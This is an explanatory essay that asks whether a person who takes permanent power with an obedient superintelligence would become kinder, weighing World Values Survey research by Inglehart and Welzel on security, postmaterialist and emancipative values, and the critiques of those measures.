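# Does security make rulers kinder? Research on values and the case of a ruler who faces no threat

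## The claim that a ruler with nothing to fear would become kinder

Rulers have often mistreated people to get land, labour, tax revenue or safety from a rival. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a ruler who had all the wealth they could ever use, and whom no rival could threaten, would lose these usual reasons for cruelty and so would probably treat people better than past rulers did. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) writes that a world leader with amazing technology and material abundance has "less instrumental reason to mess others around", meaning less reason to treat people badly as a means to some further end. Davidson offers this as a partial comfort in a paper that is otherwise worried about people seizing power with AI, but others have made it their main argument.

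The ruler in this claim is a hypothetical *controller*, a person or small group whom nobody else can remove and whose orders a superintelligence obeys. A *superintelligence* would be an AI system that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research, engineering, military planning and running large organisations. A controller could use machines to do the work of the soldiers, clerks and farmers whom earlier autocrats needed, and who could in principle refuse.

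Writers who make the argument usually also assume *post-scarcity*, meaning that machines produce goods so cheaply that a ruler could make everybody rich and hardly notice the expense. Some things would still be scarce however many factories there were, including admiration, obedience, the final say in a dispute and a particular stretch of coastline.

Nobody has ever observed a ruler with nothing to fear, so the evidence has to come from people with less power or security. Most of it concerns people with no political power at all. Surveys of about a hundred countries find that people who grow up taking survival for granted tend to be more tolerant and to care more about freedom. If security has that effect on ordinary people, perhaps it would have the same effect on a ruler.

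### The World Values Survey

Most of these findings come from the World Values Survey, in which national research teams ask representative samples of adults the same questions about family, religion, politics, trust, work and attitudes to outsiders roughly every five years. Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and the two organisations still pool their data. The pooled file for 1981 to 2022 holds 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The World Values Survey's seventh and most recent completed wave, nominally 2017 to 2022, reached 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories. With the European study's own fieldwork, the total is 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022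 Dataset* from GESIS, the German archive that keeps the European data.

*World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set*, by Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, reports that in most countries interviewers questioned respondents in person, reading from a paper or electronic questionnaire. But Canadians answered online, and Americans answered online or by telephone. The target is an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 where the population is under two million, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China and Brazil. Each team must translate the questionnaire into every language that 15% or more of the population speaks. Respondents live in private households, and nearly all are 18 or over.

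An eighth wave has been under way since January 2024, starting with Canada and Thailand, and the World Values Survey (2025) said it was aiming for more than 80 countries. Each national team has to raise the money for its own fieldwork, so countries join at very different times. According to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* outline, the study's first country began fieldwork only in December 2025. The Policy Institute at King's announced a £1m grant for a British round in 2026 in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*.

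### Existential security

Inglehart explains the survey results by *existential security*, which *Cultural Evolution* defines as "the degree to which survival seems safe or insecure". The term is unrelated to "existential risk", which writers on AI use for the risk of human extinction. Inglehart argues that for most of history people lived just above starvation, and that people in danger unite behind a strong leader, conform to the group and turn against outsiders. He calls this response the Authoritarian Reflex. After 1945, rapid economic growth, welfare states and the absence of war between major powers let a large part of one generation in the rich countries grow up without fearing for their survival. Their priorities moved from economic and physical safety towards what Inglehart calls *self-expression values*: tolerance of foreigners and of gay people, equality between men and women,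 free speech, and a say in decisions.

In Inglehart's theory, the shift towards postmaterialist values depends on circumstances. The sociologist Robert Brym read him as predicting a steady drift regardless, but Inglehart replied in *After Postmaterialism* that rising security drives the shift. By the same logic, falling security should reverse it.

Two features of the theory matter for the case of a ruler. First, the word "seems" in the definition makes security depend on how safe people feel. Inglehart thinks that many people in rich countries have become less secure in recent decades despite those countries' abundant resources, and he blames growing inequality, so a controller with limitless goods might not feel safe. Second, Inglehart built the theory to explain publics. It explains a good deal about what sort of leader frightened people want, but much less about how leaders behave when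 they themselves are frightened or safe.

Even so, no other body of data this large bears on whether safety changes what people value. Studying that question requires people who differ greatly in how safe they are, and it requires asking their societies the same questions again after conditions have changed. The World Values Survey is, by its own description, the only academic study that covers very poor to very rich societies in all the main cultural zones. Including poor countries presumably adds error, since survey organisations there are often less developed. Inglehart tested whether this added error outweighed the added variety. If it did, dropping the poorer countries should have improved the data's power to predict social outcomes. Dropping them made the predictions considerably worse. That is a good reason to trust the breadth of the data, though prediction alone cannot show that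 security causes the values.

### Caring more, or paying less

"Kinder" can mean two things here, and much of the disagreement over controllers depends on which one a writer has in mind.

*Benevolence* here means giving weight to the welfare of the people one has power over, in one's actions as well as one's stated opinions.

Let *w* be the weight the ruler gives to the subjects' welfare, with the ruler's own welfare counting as 1. If a policy brings the subjects a benefit *b* and the ruler a loss *c*, the ruler adopts it when *w* × *b* is greater than *c*. For example, a ruler with a *w* of 0.01 values a policy worth 100 to the subjects at only 1, and rejects it if the loss would be 50.

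The outcome can change in two ways. If the ruler's *w* rises to 0.6, the policy becomes worth 60 to the ruler and passes at its original cost. This is a case of *changed values*. If *w* stays at 0.01 but new technology cuts the cost to 0.5, the policy also passes, though the ruler cares no more about the subjects than before. This is a case of *cheaper generosity*.

The difference may not matter much to somebody who only wants food and medicine. It matters a great deal when kindness requires a sacrifice that machines cannot reduce. Letting critics speak, letting people leave, and letting others make final decisions all reduce a ruler's status or control, however productive the machines are. A ruler whose *w* is exactly zero won't make even a small sacrifice for others. If *w* is negative, because the ruler enjoys other people's suffering or wants revenge, abundance makes cruelty easier too.

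Davidson's version of the claim fits either reading, since it says only that a human who had taken over might act more morally once firmly in power. Survey research is relevant only to the reading in which values change, because interviewers ask people what they think is justifiable, whom they trust and what they want their country to put first. They do not observe what people do for others when helping requires less sacrifice.

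### From the surveys to the ruler

*Accountability* is dependence on others who can refuse, punish or remove the ruler. It differs from insecurity, though the two are easily confused. A popular prime minister with a large majority and a guaranteed pension is a *secure ruler*, at little risk of losing office, wealth or life, but still has to answer to courts, to parliament and eventually to voters. A controller would also be secure but would answer to nobody.

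The surveys support the claim that a ruler with nothing to fear would become kinder only if five things are true. If any of them is false, the claim might still be true for other reasons. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and treated the five as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three.

1. Security shifts the values of populations. This could fail if something else about the countries concerned does the work. *World Value Drift*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson, summarises a study of 76 nations surveyed more than once between 1981 and 2022. As Western countries grew richer they moved towards emancipative values (roughly, support for personal autonomy and free choice). In most non-Western countries rising wealth did not have that effect. Wealth is only a stand-in for security, but a pattern like this might mean that Western history matters more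 than safety does.

2. The shift happens within an adult's life. Inglehart and Norris, in *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties*, attribute tolerance to "growing up" with survival taken for granted, and a controller might come to power at 55. A person who went hungry as a child may still hoard food in a comfortable retirement.

3. The values that shift amount to benevolence towards people in one's power. An employer can support same-sex marriage and free speech and still underpay the cleaner. Security may also free people to care about things that are no help to outsiders. The Institute for Social Research's *Inglehart says European social democracy is a victim of its own success* reports his suggestion that welfare states relieved Europeans of material worries, and that concerns about race, religion and nationalism then became key to votes for right-wing candidates. This sits uneasily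 with his better-known view that insecurity is what feeds such movements.

4. The effect holds for people who answer to nobody. Survey respondents have employers, neighbours and courts to reckon with, however safe they feel. A landlord in a town full of empty flats has reason to be considerate. If he bought every flat in town he would be more secure than before, and his tenants might find him a good deal less pleasant.

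5. The effect continues when security becomes total. It might level off long before that. A family that escapes hunger worries less and may well become more generous, but doubling the contents of a full larder probably does nothing further. Past some point the effect could even reverse, if part of what keeps people considerate is the knowledge that they may one day need help. The safest respondents in the surveys still fall ill and lose jobs, and they still depend on other people to look after them when they are old.

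## Western Europe after 1945: values that changed by generation

The best evidence that security changes a population's values comes from Western Europe after the Second World War. But much of that change seems to have happened as older people died and younger people replaced them, which is the main reason to doubt that security would do much to change a ruler who acquires it in middle age.

In early 1970, polling firms asked about 10,000 people in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands to pick the two most desirable goals from a list of four:

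- keeping order in the country
- letting the public have more say in major political decisions
- stopping prices from rising
- safeguarding free speech

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), Inglehart sorted people by the pair they chose. He later called those who chose order and prices *materialists* and those who chose more say and free speech *postmaterialists*. Any other pair counts as mixed, and about half of the respondents gave a mixed or incomplete answer. A group's score on this *postmaterialism index* is its percentage of postmaterialists minus its percentage of materialists, so a group with 15% postmaterialists and 35% materialists scores -20.

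Nearly everybody approves of all four goals, so Inglehart had people choose among them to see which they would put first. Their choices correlated with their other opinions. On average across the six countries, 71% of postmaterialists approved of the recent student demonstrations, compared with 16% of materialists.

Age made a great difference to the answers in every country:

| Country, 1970 | Materialist, aged 16–24 | Materialist, 65 and over | Postmaterialist, aged 16–24 | Postmaterialist, 65 and over |
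|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 20% | 44% | 29% | 5% |
| Belgium | 19% | 45% | 26% | 2% |
| Italy | 18% | 54% | 28% | 4% |
| France | 21% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| West Germany | 21% | 56% | 23% | 2% |
| Britain | 25% | 50% | 14% | 5% |

Britain was the richest of the six countries before the war and grew the most slowly after it. Inglehart therefore expected older Britons to be more postmaterialist than their contemporaries on the Continent, and the gap between young and old to be smallest in Britain. Both predictions were correct, though older Britons were only slightly more postmaterialist than older Dutch people. He also expected young Italians, who lived in the poorest of the six countries, to be less postmaterialist than young Britons. But twice as many young Italians as young Britons were postmaterialist, and he had no explanation for this.

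### Why the theory needs two hypotheses

Inglehart developed the argument in a book, *The Silent Revolution*, in 1977. It rests on two hypotheses.

According to the *scarcity hypothesis*, people give priority to whatever they need most urgently and have too little of. A man lost in a desert thinks of little but water until he finds some, and then starts to think about food. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) compares this to diminishing marginal utility, the economic principle that each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before.

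On its own, the scarcity hypothesis does not explain why older and younger Western Europeans had different priorities in 1970. A 70-year-old and a 20-year-old in France lived in the same prosperous country, so their priorities should have been fairly similar if only present conditions mattered.

Inglehart therefore added the *socialization hypothesis*, that conditions before adulthood largely set a person's basic values, which change little afterwards. His example is a miser who was poor as a child, saw thrift as the way out, and keeps hoarding long after he becomes rich. This hypothesis was also insufficient on its own, because it implies that generations with different childhoods will differ, but not that the more comfortable generation will care more about free speech. Together, the two hypotheses predict that prosperity makes a country more postmaterialist after a delay of 15 or 20 years,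 when children raised during the boom become old enough to vote.

### Telling generations from ageing

A single survey cannot show whether the theory is right. The young people of 1970 may have preferred free speech to stable prices because they had no mortgages, and would adopt their parents' view once they did. Researchers call this a *life-cycle effect*. A *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between people born at different times, and a *period effect* is a change that affects people of all ages at once, such as a scare about inflation.

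Researchers try to separate the three with *cohort analysis*, which follows people born in the same span of years through many surveys. Different people are interviewed each time, but those born between 1946 and 1955, for example, are always a sample of the same generation. If people turn materialist with age, every generation's score should fall over the decades. If childhood fixes their values, each score should stay roughly level, with younger generations above older ones. A period effect should make all the scores rise or fall together.

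The method matters because a population's average can change both when living people change their answers and when each cohort's share of the population changes. Suppose that half the adults belong to an older cohort that scores -40 and half to a younger one that scores 0, so the average is -20. Thirty years later, the older cohort has died and a new one that scores +5 has replaced it. The average is now +2.5, though nobody has changed their mind. Inglehart regards this process, called *cohort replacement*, as the main way in which basic values change.

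Inglehart followed the six countries from 1970 to 2006. In 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one overall and by more than 12 to one among people aged 65 and over. By 2006, postmaterialists were slightly ahead. Three cohorts born between 1956 and 1985 had replaced the three oldest cohorts, born between 1886 and 1925, in the samples. The cohorts that remained throughout had not become more materialist with age, and most had become slightly less so.

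By then the shift towards postmaterialism was slowing. All four post-war cohorts scored about +5, and the two youngest, born after 1965, seemed slightly less postmaterialist than the two before them. Inglehart's explanation is that growing up in Western Europe had stopped becoming more secure, which he blames on inequality, cuts to the welfare state and high youth unemployment. Unless security began to rise again, he expected the shift to end over the following two decades, as the last people born before 1946 left the surveys.

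The youngest of those people are now over 80, so the forecast should be coming true about now. The 2006 figures cannot show whether it was right, because they include nobody born after 1985 and predate both the financial crisis of 2008 and the high inflation of 2022. Inglehart's theory implies that both events should have pushed scores down for a while. The generations still differed widely in 2006 on the broader self-expression values, and he expected further change.

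### Prices, jobs and schooling

Early critics argued that young people would grow out of their postmaterialism. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, replies that three decades of surveys have refuted this claim, because they did not become less postmaterialist as they aged. He also points out that young and old people have similar values in poor countries without much growth. If ageing made people traditional, the gap between young and old should appear everywhere.

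A second dispute is about what the index measures. One of its four goals is fighting rising prices, and people care more about prices when they are rising. Inglehart accepts this, and his chart for 1970 to 1999 shows every cohort's score falling when inflation rose and recovering when inflation fell. He treats these movements as period effects that did not last.

Clarke and Dutt (1991), in *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies*, thought the problem was more basic, because the list has no item about unemployment. In the early 1980s inflation fell across Western Europe and unemployment rose. A worker whose worry shifted from prices in 1975 to his job in 1985 had no item to choose for the new worry. If he stopped choosing prices, his two choices had to come from order, more say and free speech, and he could no longer count as a materialist. Losing his job security might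 therefore have made him look more postmaterialist.

Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999) tested this by experiment in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*. In Canada in 1996, they gave half their respondents the usual list and the other half a list with "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices". Prices came first for 15% of those given the usual list, while jobs came first for 52% of those given the new one. The balance of postmaterialists over materialists was -8 with the usual list and -27 with the new one. In western Germany, the same change lowered it from -14 to -35.

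In 1997 they gave the same Germans both lists, about 15 minutes apart. On average, about a third changed category. Of the western Germans classed as postmaterialist on the usual list, 69% were no longer classed that way when they could choose unemployment instead. Their basic values are unlikely to have changed that quickly.

Inglehart and his colleague Abramson had already offered a statistical reply in *Economic security and value change* (1994). After they allowed for inflation and unemployment, a trend towards postmaterialism remained in all eight West European countries with long enough records. Clarke and his co-authors were not persuaded, because a steady trend over such a short period might only reflect the switch from high inflation to high unemployment. In *Measuring postmaterialism* (1999), Inglehart and Abramson answered a separate charge, that people's first and second choices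 are unrelated, by showing that the index predicted other opinions well.

The experiments seriously weaken the index as a measure of how much a country's values have changed over time. They weaken the evidence for differences between generations less, because old and young people answered the same list in the same year. In the German data of Clarke and colleagues, the odds of being postmaterialist rather than materialist were roughly 15 times as high for people aged 18 to 25 as for the oldest group, even after allowing for education, income, economic worries and the version of the list. However, the same analysis found no reliable difference by age in Canada.

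The critics' point about inflation also weakens Inglehart's answer on ageing. Age is the survey year minus the year of birth, so data alone cannot fully separate the steady effects of age, survey year and birth year. A cohort whose score stays level for 30 years may not have changed, or it may have moved 15 points towards materialism as it aged while falling inflation raised its score by the same amount. The comparison with poor countries is therefore better evidence against the ageing theory than the level scores are.

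In *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, Duch and Taylor (1993) tested the link with childhood using surveys from eight West European countries between 1973 and 1984. National income and inflation when respondents were about 11 explained almost nothing about their answers as adults. Education was the best predictor for individuals, and inflation at the time of the survey was the best predictor for whole cohorts. They suspect that schools teach people to value free speech and participation, and that younger Europeans were more postmaterialist because they had spent longer at school.

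Their test left out everyone born before about 1939, because good economic statistics were lacking for the years before 1950. This excluded most of the people who grew up during the Depression and the war. If the important difference is between a frightening childhood and a safe one, a comparison among children of the 1950s and 1960s could easily miss it. Still, Inglehart has no direct measure of childhood security either. In 1971 he used education as a stand-in for parents' wealth, and conceded that schooling probably had some effect of its own.

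### A population of one

Cohort replacement can change a population's average values as new people join and old people leave, but it cannot change the values of a single ruler who stays in power. Any effect of security on that ruler's values has to happen within one adult.

If the socialization hypothesis is right, a person who gained total security at 50 would largely keep the priorities they formed in childhood, like the miser. Someone who had grown up comfortable and tolerant might rule tolerantly, but mostly because of that childhood and not because of the security that came with power. Anyone who wanted a kind ruler would therefore do better to ask how the candidates were brought up than to count on security to make them kind.

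The problem would get worse with time. In an ordinary democracy, each new generation eventually supplies the voters and then the ministers. By 2080, a ruler born in 1980 who took permanent control in 2030 would be using views formed in the 1980s and 1990s to govern people born in 2060. If medicine could keep the ruler alive indefinitely, there would not even be a successor to bring change. If the ruler did die, power might pass to an heir raised in perfect safety, and the theory gives more reason for hope about the heir.

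The index is also hard to apply to a ruler. A citizen who wants people to have "more say" is asking for a share of someone else's power, while a ruler who gave the same answer would be offering to give up some of their own. The scarcity hypothesis explains why well-fed citizens come to want autonomy, the next thing they lack, but a ruler who faces no threat already has more autonomy than anyone alive. Such a ruler might still lack esteem, which is also on Inglehart's list of postmaterialist goals. People can seek esteem by building hospitals or by punishing anyone who laughs at them.

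### Adults who did change

Inglehart claimed only that people become less likely to change after they grow up, and he called the idea that adults can't change ridiculous. His 1971 article also contains the best evidence that adults' values can change. Between 1949 and 1963, the West German polling institute EMNID repeatedly asked people which of four freedoms mattered most to them. In 1949, with the country still in ruins, 35% chose freedom from want and 26% chose freedom of speech. By 1963, after the fastest recovery in the country's history, 15% chose freedom from want and 56% chose freedom of speech.

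Inglehart estimated that young people reaching adulthood and old people dying explained only about a third of the change up to 1962. Support for free speech rose by 21 points in that time, so about 14 points came from people who were adults throughout. In 1962, 34% of Germans over 65 put free speech first, a larger share than in the whole country in 1949, when this group was already past 50. Many of them seem to have changed their answer in late middle age, unless they were unusually keen on free speech in 1949.

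So a person can respond to new security at 50. The period effects of inflation fade when prices settle, but a controller's security would be permanent, and a response that lasts as long as its cause might be permanent too. Cohort averages are also weak evidence that individuals' values stay the same, since people changing in opposite directions can leave the average unchanged. Duch and Taylor cite a study by Van Deth that questioned the same Dutch people over five years and found their answers quite unstable. That instability might only reflect careless answers, and it gives no reason to expect people to become kinder.

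It isn't clear, though, that the Germans' values changed in the sense that matters here. Someone with fixed tastes will ask for bread when bread is short and for newspapers when it isn't. The scarcity hypothesis attributes this shift to diminishing marginal utility, so a ruler's most urgent wants could change while the ruler's concern for other people stayed the same. West Germans also spent those years in a new democracy, where they could get used to free speech and learn to like it. The polls cannot separate the effect of prosperity from the effect of living under a government they could vote out.

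It also matters how insecure people were to begin with. Inglehart called the German recovery exceptional because so many people's circumstances rarely change so much so fast. Most plausible controllers would already be rich, so more money would not relieve any hunger. The German case is a better comparison for a dictator who has expected a coup for years and no longer needs to, because he would feel much safer than before. Inglehart mentions a conscientious objector whose concern for others did depend on his circumstances. The man volunteered for an experiment on semi-starvation and after some weeks lost interest in social welfare work. Feeding him would presumably have restored his earlier interest, which is different from making him more interested than he had ever been. Trials that gave money to adults, covered in a later section, are a more direct test.

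Adults can also become more tolerant without becoming safer. In 1981, 44% of people in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands thought homosexuality was never justifiable, according to figures in Inglehart's 2008 paper. By 2006, 21% did. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, the figure was 34% in 1981. People old enough for the 1981 survey still made up roughly half of adults in 2006, and if they had all kept their views, fewer than one in ten younger adults could have held that opinion. Many of the older half probably changed their minds, during decades when, by Inglehart's account, economic security in Western Europe had largely stopped rising. Perhaps a son or a colleague came out to them, or they lost an argument. A ruler whom nobody dares to contradict would have fewer such experiences.

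## A hundred countries: what emancipative values measure

The six countries in Inglehart's first surveys were neighbours that grew rich at about the same time, so their shared history might explain their values just as well as their security does. Comparing about a hundred countries, from very poor to very rich, tests the link between security and values more widely and shows more clearly which values go with prosperity. People living under a ruler nobody could remove would benefit from only some of those values.

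The German political scientist Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart for many years, published a detailed theory of the global pattern as a book in 2013. In *Freedom Rising*, the slides of a lecture on that book, Welzel (2014) argues that people come to value freedom when they have the means to use it.

### When freedom becomes useful

A free press is of little use to a farmer who cannot read and spends every daylight hour growing food, but it is much more useful to his granddaughter, who has a degree, some savings and friends in three cities. Welzel calls such means *action resources*, which may be material (money and equipment), intellectual (knowledge and skills) or connective (contact with other people). The more people can do, the more they need guarantees that nobody will stop them. People tend to value what is useful to them, so they care more about freedom as their resources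 grow. Eventually they act together and press their rulers to guarantee it by law.

Welzel calls the whole process *human empowerment*. The values in the middle of it, *emancipative values*, are support for personal autonomy, gender equality, free choice in private life and a popular voice in decisions.

Inglehart's account starts with the absence of fear, and Welzel's with having options. A controller would have both to an extreme degree, but Welzel's reasoning gives little cause to expect a benevolent controller. A guarantee of free speech is useful to someone others might silence, and nobody could silence a controller. If people value freedoms because they need them, a controller has no reason to start valuing such guarantees.

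Welzel also argues that the resources people share with most of their society strengthen emancipative values "much more than what they have on top of others". He calls this the *solidarity thesis*. A controller's power is by definition something that other people lack, so it should strengthen the controller's emancipative values much less than shared resources would. If the controller made everybody rich, shared resources would grow, and the thesis would predict more emancipative values in the population and perhaps in the controller too, but the controller would have had to be generous already to do this.

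Welzel compared generations in 80 countries over several decades to find out whether resources come first. He concluded that causation runs mainly from resources to values to rights. His series for values starts in 1940, four decades before the World Values Survey. *Online Appendix ⦁ Freedom Rising* describes a method for estimating the missing scores backwards in time. Any such estimate assumes that something about people's values held steady in the meantime, so the early part of the series is weaker evidence than the surveys.

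Political scientists disagree about the last step, from values to rights. Inglehart and Welzel, in *Changing Mass Priorities*, found that a public's self-expression values in 1990 accounted for over half of the change in countries' levels of democracy after the mid-1980s, allowing for how democratic they had been before. But Korotayev, Zinkina and colleagues (2019), in *Human Values and Modernization*, cite work by Dahlum and Knutsen in which experience of democracy strengthened self-expression values, but the values did not make democracy more likely. If Dahlum and Knutsen are right, democracy, which a controller would have ended for everybody, may explain some of the tolerance that Inglehart credits to security, as it may have done in post-war West Germany.

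### The twelve questions

Welzel measures emancipative values with twelve items from the World Values Survey, in four parts of three items each:

| Part | What interviewers ask | Answers that raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Which qualities are especially important for children to learn at home | Choosing independence; choosing imagination; not choosing obedience |
| Equality | Whether men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce; whether university matters more for a boy; whether men make better political leaders | Disagreeing with each statement |
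| Choice | Whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable, each on a scale from 1 to 10 | Answers nearer to "always justifiable" |
| Voice | Which national aims are most and second most important | Choosing free speech; more say in government decisions; more say at work and in the community |

Welzel scores each item from 0 to 1, averages the three items in each part, then averages the four parts.

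Suppose a woman chooses independence as a quality to encourage in children, but neither imagination nor obedience. She gets two points out of three for autonomy, or 0.67. She disagrees that men have more right to jobs (1 point) and that university matters more for boys (0.75), but agrees that men make better leaders (0.25), so these answers also average 0.67. She rates homosexuality and abortion 4 each and divorce 7, which average 0.44 on Welzel's converted scale. Free speech is her second most important aim, worth half a point, and she chooses neither of the other two voice items, so her voice score is 0.17. Her overall score is the average of the four, 0.49.

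High scores are rare. Of roughly 250,000 respondents in one of Welzel's charts, about three quarters scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and fewer than 3% scored above 0.8.

### What the questions have to do with kindness

None of the twelve items is a direct question about whether the respondent would make a sacrifice to help someone, though some are more relevant to benevolence than others.

The autonomy items are about bringing up children. Someone who does not prize obedience in a child may also be more tolerant of disobedient subjects, though plenty of people who like imaginative children are harsh with their employees. The list that interviewers read out also includes unselfishness, and tolerance and respect for other people, but neither counts towards the index.

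Among the equality items, the one about scarce jobs comes closest to measuring willingness to sacrifice, because a man who disagrees with it gives up an advantage. A controller doesn't compete for jobs, so he would give up nothing by disagreeing. The university item measures fairness between sons and daughters. The item about leaders mostly measures beliefs about ability, and a ruler could think women and men are equally good at politics and still let neither hold office.

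The choice items matter a great deal to people whom governments have punished for their private lives. A ruler who finds homosexuality justifiable has one less reason to imprison gay people. But leaving people alone requires very little of a ruler, and it is different from feeding or protecting them. Concern for others can even lower the score, since someone who opposes abortion for the sake of the foetus scores lower than someone who finds it always justifiable out of indifference.

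The voice items come closest to measuring restraint in the use of power. Two of them also appear in the postmaterialism index, and they are as hard to apply to a ruler here as in that index.

The index leaves out mercy to a defeated enemy, giving money away, the treatment of prisoners, and what respondents would do with power over other people.

Welzel also has an index of *secular values*, which covers religion, deference to authority, trust in institutions and strictness about rules. Inglehart and Welzel expect rising security to increase secular values too. Respondents score higher on this index if they think that taking a bribe or cheating on taxes can sometimes be justified. So a population could change as modernisation theory predicts and become less scrupulous in some respects.

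### Openness and care for others

The index includes no questions about kindness, but people with emancipative values might still be kinder on average. Some scholars have suspected the opposite, that wanting to express oneself is a polite form of egoism. Welzel tested this in *How selfish are self-expression values* (2010), using a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

Schwartz arranges basic values along two axes. One runs from *conservation* (safety, conformity and tradition) to *openness to change* (independence and excitement). The other runs from *self-enhancement* (power and achievement) to *self-transcendence* (concern for everyone's welfare, and care for people close to oneself, which Schwartz calls benevolence). The second axis is much more relevant to how a ruler treats people.

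Welzel found that self-expression values were associated with altruism, especially at high levels, and with trust in people and peaceful collective action. The altruism finding is more useful because the standard self-expression index already includes items on trust and signing petitions, so anyone using it unaltered would find links with trust and collective action partly because the index already counts them. But the altruism measure relies on people's own descriptions of what matters to them, and most people like to think of themselves as helpful.

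Neuroscience News' *Altruism Changing Western Society* describes a further test, in which Welzel and his colleagues ran experiments with people who had answered the survey's sixth wave. The article links emancipative values to helpful behaviour. Behaviour is better evidence than self-description, but the participants were ordinary citizens, not rulers.

Korotayev and colleagues used Schwartz's questions from the 2005 to 2014 surveys to calculate how closely each axis correlated with income per person across countries. A correlation of 1 means that two things rise together perfectly, -1 means that one falls perfectly as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.

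| Correlation with national income per person | Europe | Asia and North Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Self-enhancement | -0.65 | 0.34 |

People in richer countries were more open to change in both regions. In Europe they also put less weight on wealth and success and more on other people, but in Asia and North Africa they put more weight on wealth and success.

There are two possible explanations. Asian and North African countries may be at an earlier stage, so that self-enhancement rises first and falls later, as it may have done in Japan and Taiwan, where it is low. Or prosperity may affect values differently in different civilisations. Korotayev and colleagues tend to favour the second explanation, because self-enhancement was still rising in the East at incomes of $15,000 to $30,000 per person, while in Europe it was already falling at those incomes.

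The evidence for a separate Eastern pattern is fairly weak. The 0.34 figure excludes Japan and Taiwan, the two countries that best fit the idea of stages, while the 0.42 figure includes them. The 0.34 figure also excludes the Gulf oil producers, a special case covered in a later section. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat openness and care for others as one thing. Someone made secure by a superintelligence might become more adventurous, creative and tolerant of unusual ways of living, but also more eager to be admired.

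### Countries and people

Across countries, values and development are very strongly linked. Inglehart and Welzel report a correlation of 0.81 between self-expression values and income per person in 86 societies. Statistically, national income therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in countries' average values (0.81² ≈ 0.66).

A person's country predicts their values far better than their income, education, occupation, sex or region does. Highly educated Chinese people have clearly different values from highly educated Japanese people. Highly educated Americans have basic values closer to those of less educated Americans than to those of educated Europeans.

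This matters because the claim about controllers is a claim about a person. Drawing a conclusion about individuals from a pattern among groups is called *ecological inference*, and it can go badly wrong. Here is an invented example, with three people in each of three countries:

| Country | Incomes | Average income | Everyone's emancipative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 | $4,000 | 0.30 |
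| B | $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 | $20,000 | 0.45 |
| C | $30,000, $50,000, $70,000 | $50,000 | 0.60 |

Within each country, rich and poor people have identical scores. The richest person in B and the poorest person in C both earn $30,000, but they score 0.45 and 0.60. A researcher who had only the country averages would find a correlation of about 0.98 between wealth and values, and might wrongly conclude that making a person richer makes them more emancipative. Putting all nine people into one sample still gives a correlation of about 0.86, all of which comes from differences between countries.

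In this example, the cause must be something that people in a country share, such as schools, laws, newspapers, or the prosperity of everyone around them. Giving B's richest person another million dollars would not change any of those.

Real countries are less extreme. Inglehart and Norris write that in rich countries postmaterialist values were most common among the younger and more secure groups, so security probably has some effect within countries too. But the effect must be much smaller than the contrast between Sweden and Zimbabwe suggests. Inglehart and Welzel themselves warn against assuming that a pattern at one level holds at another. They argue only that national averages are legitimate measures of nations.

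### Do the questions mean the same everywhere?

All of these comparisons assume that a score of 0.5 means the same thing in Pakistan as in Denmark. Survey researchers test this assumption, called *measurement invariance*, in stages. The weakest requirement is that answers to the questions that make up the score are related to one another in every country. If people who favour free speech also tend to accept divorce in one country, but the two opinions are unrelated in another, a score combining them has no common meaning. Stricter versions require these links to be equally strong everywhere, and the same answer to reflect the same opinion.

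Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the survey's main value measures and concluded that most were comparable only among a few rich Western societies. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, noted that they had covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them with one country each, and had slightly altered the index. He repeated the tests with data from 99 countries in all ten zones, and the index failed even the weakest requirement for comparability. In every zone, at least one item had a weak link to the rest, no reliable link, or a link in the wrong direction. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense*, recalls that he tried similar tests on the self-expression index and could not fit a workable model.

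With a more lenient statistical method, Sokolov found that only the choice items, on homosexuality, abortion and divorce, were comparable across all the countries. So the safest comparisons in this literature are about sexual and family freedom rather than voice, the part that has the most to do with power.

Welzel and Inglehart replied to the earlier critics in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argue that the tests suit a measure of personality, where one hidden trait produces all the answers. Their index is more like an athlete's total in a decathlon, which is meaningful whether or not good runners tend to be good throwers. On this view, the index should be judged by whether national scores predict other facts about nations. Their value measures statistically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in several dozen indicators of development, cultural heritage and government.

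Sokolov's answer is partly about how the theory is supposed to work. Welzel and Inglehart think that prosperity changes what individuals want, and that those individuals then press for democracy. If the change passes through individuals, their values have to be measurable. His other point is that a person's answer contains two kinds of error:

*answer = true opinion + error shared by the whole country + error of that individual*

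Averaging over a thousand people removes most of the individual error but not the error they share. Imagine two countries where nearly everybody approves of something equally strongly and answers on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in one country prefer extreme answers and people in the other prefer moderate ones, the first country's average will be near 4 and the second's near 3. The researcher sees a large difference in values where there is none. Such errors can also make two attitudes look more closely related than they are, and Sokolov's simulation suggests that they could double a correlation.

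The effect was modest where he could check it with real data. Countries that score higher on choice have fewer people willing to fight for their country, and correcting the choice scores for error weakened that correlation only from -0.50 to -0.44. The link with national income should be fairly safe too, because income figures do not come from the same questionnaire. Shared errors unrelated to wealth would weaken the correlation of 0.81. Errors could create it only if they varied with wealth, for instance because people with more schooling use the scales differently.

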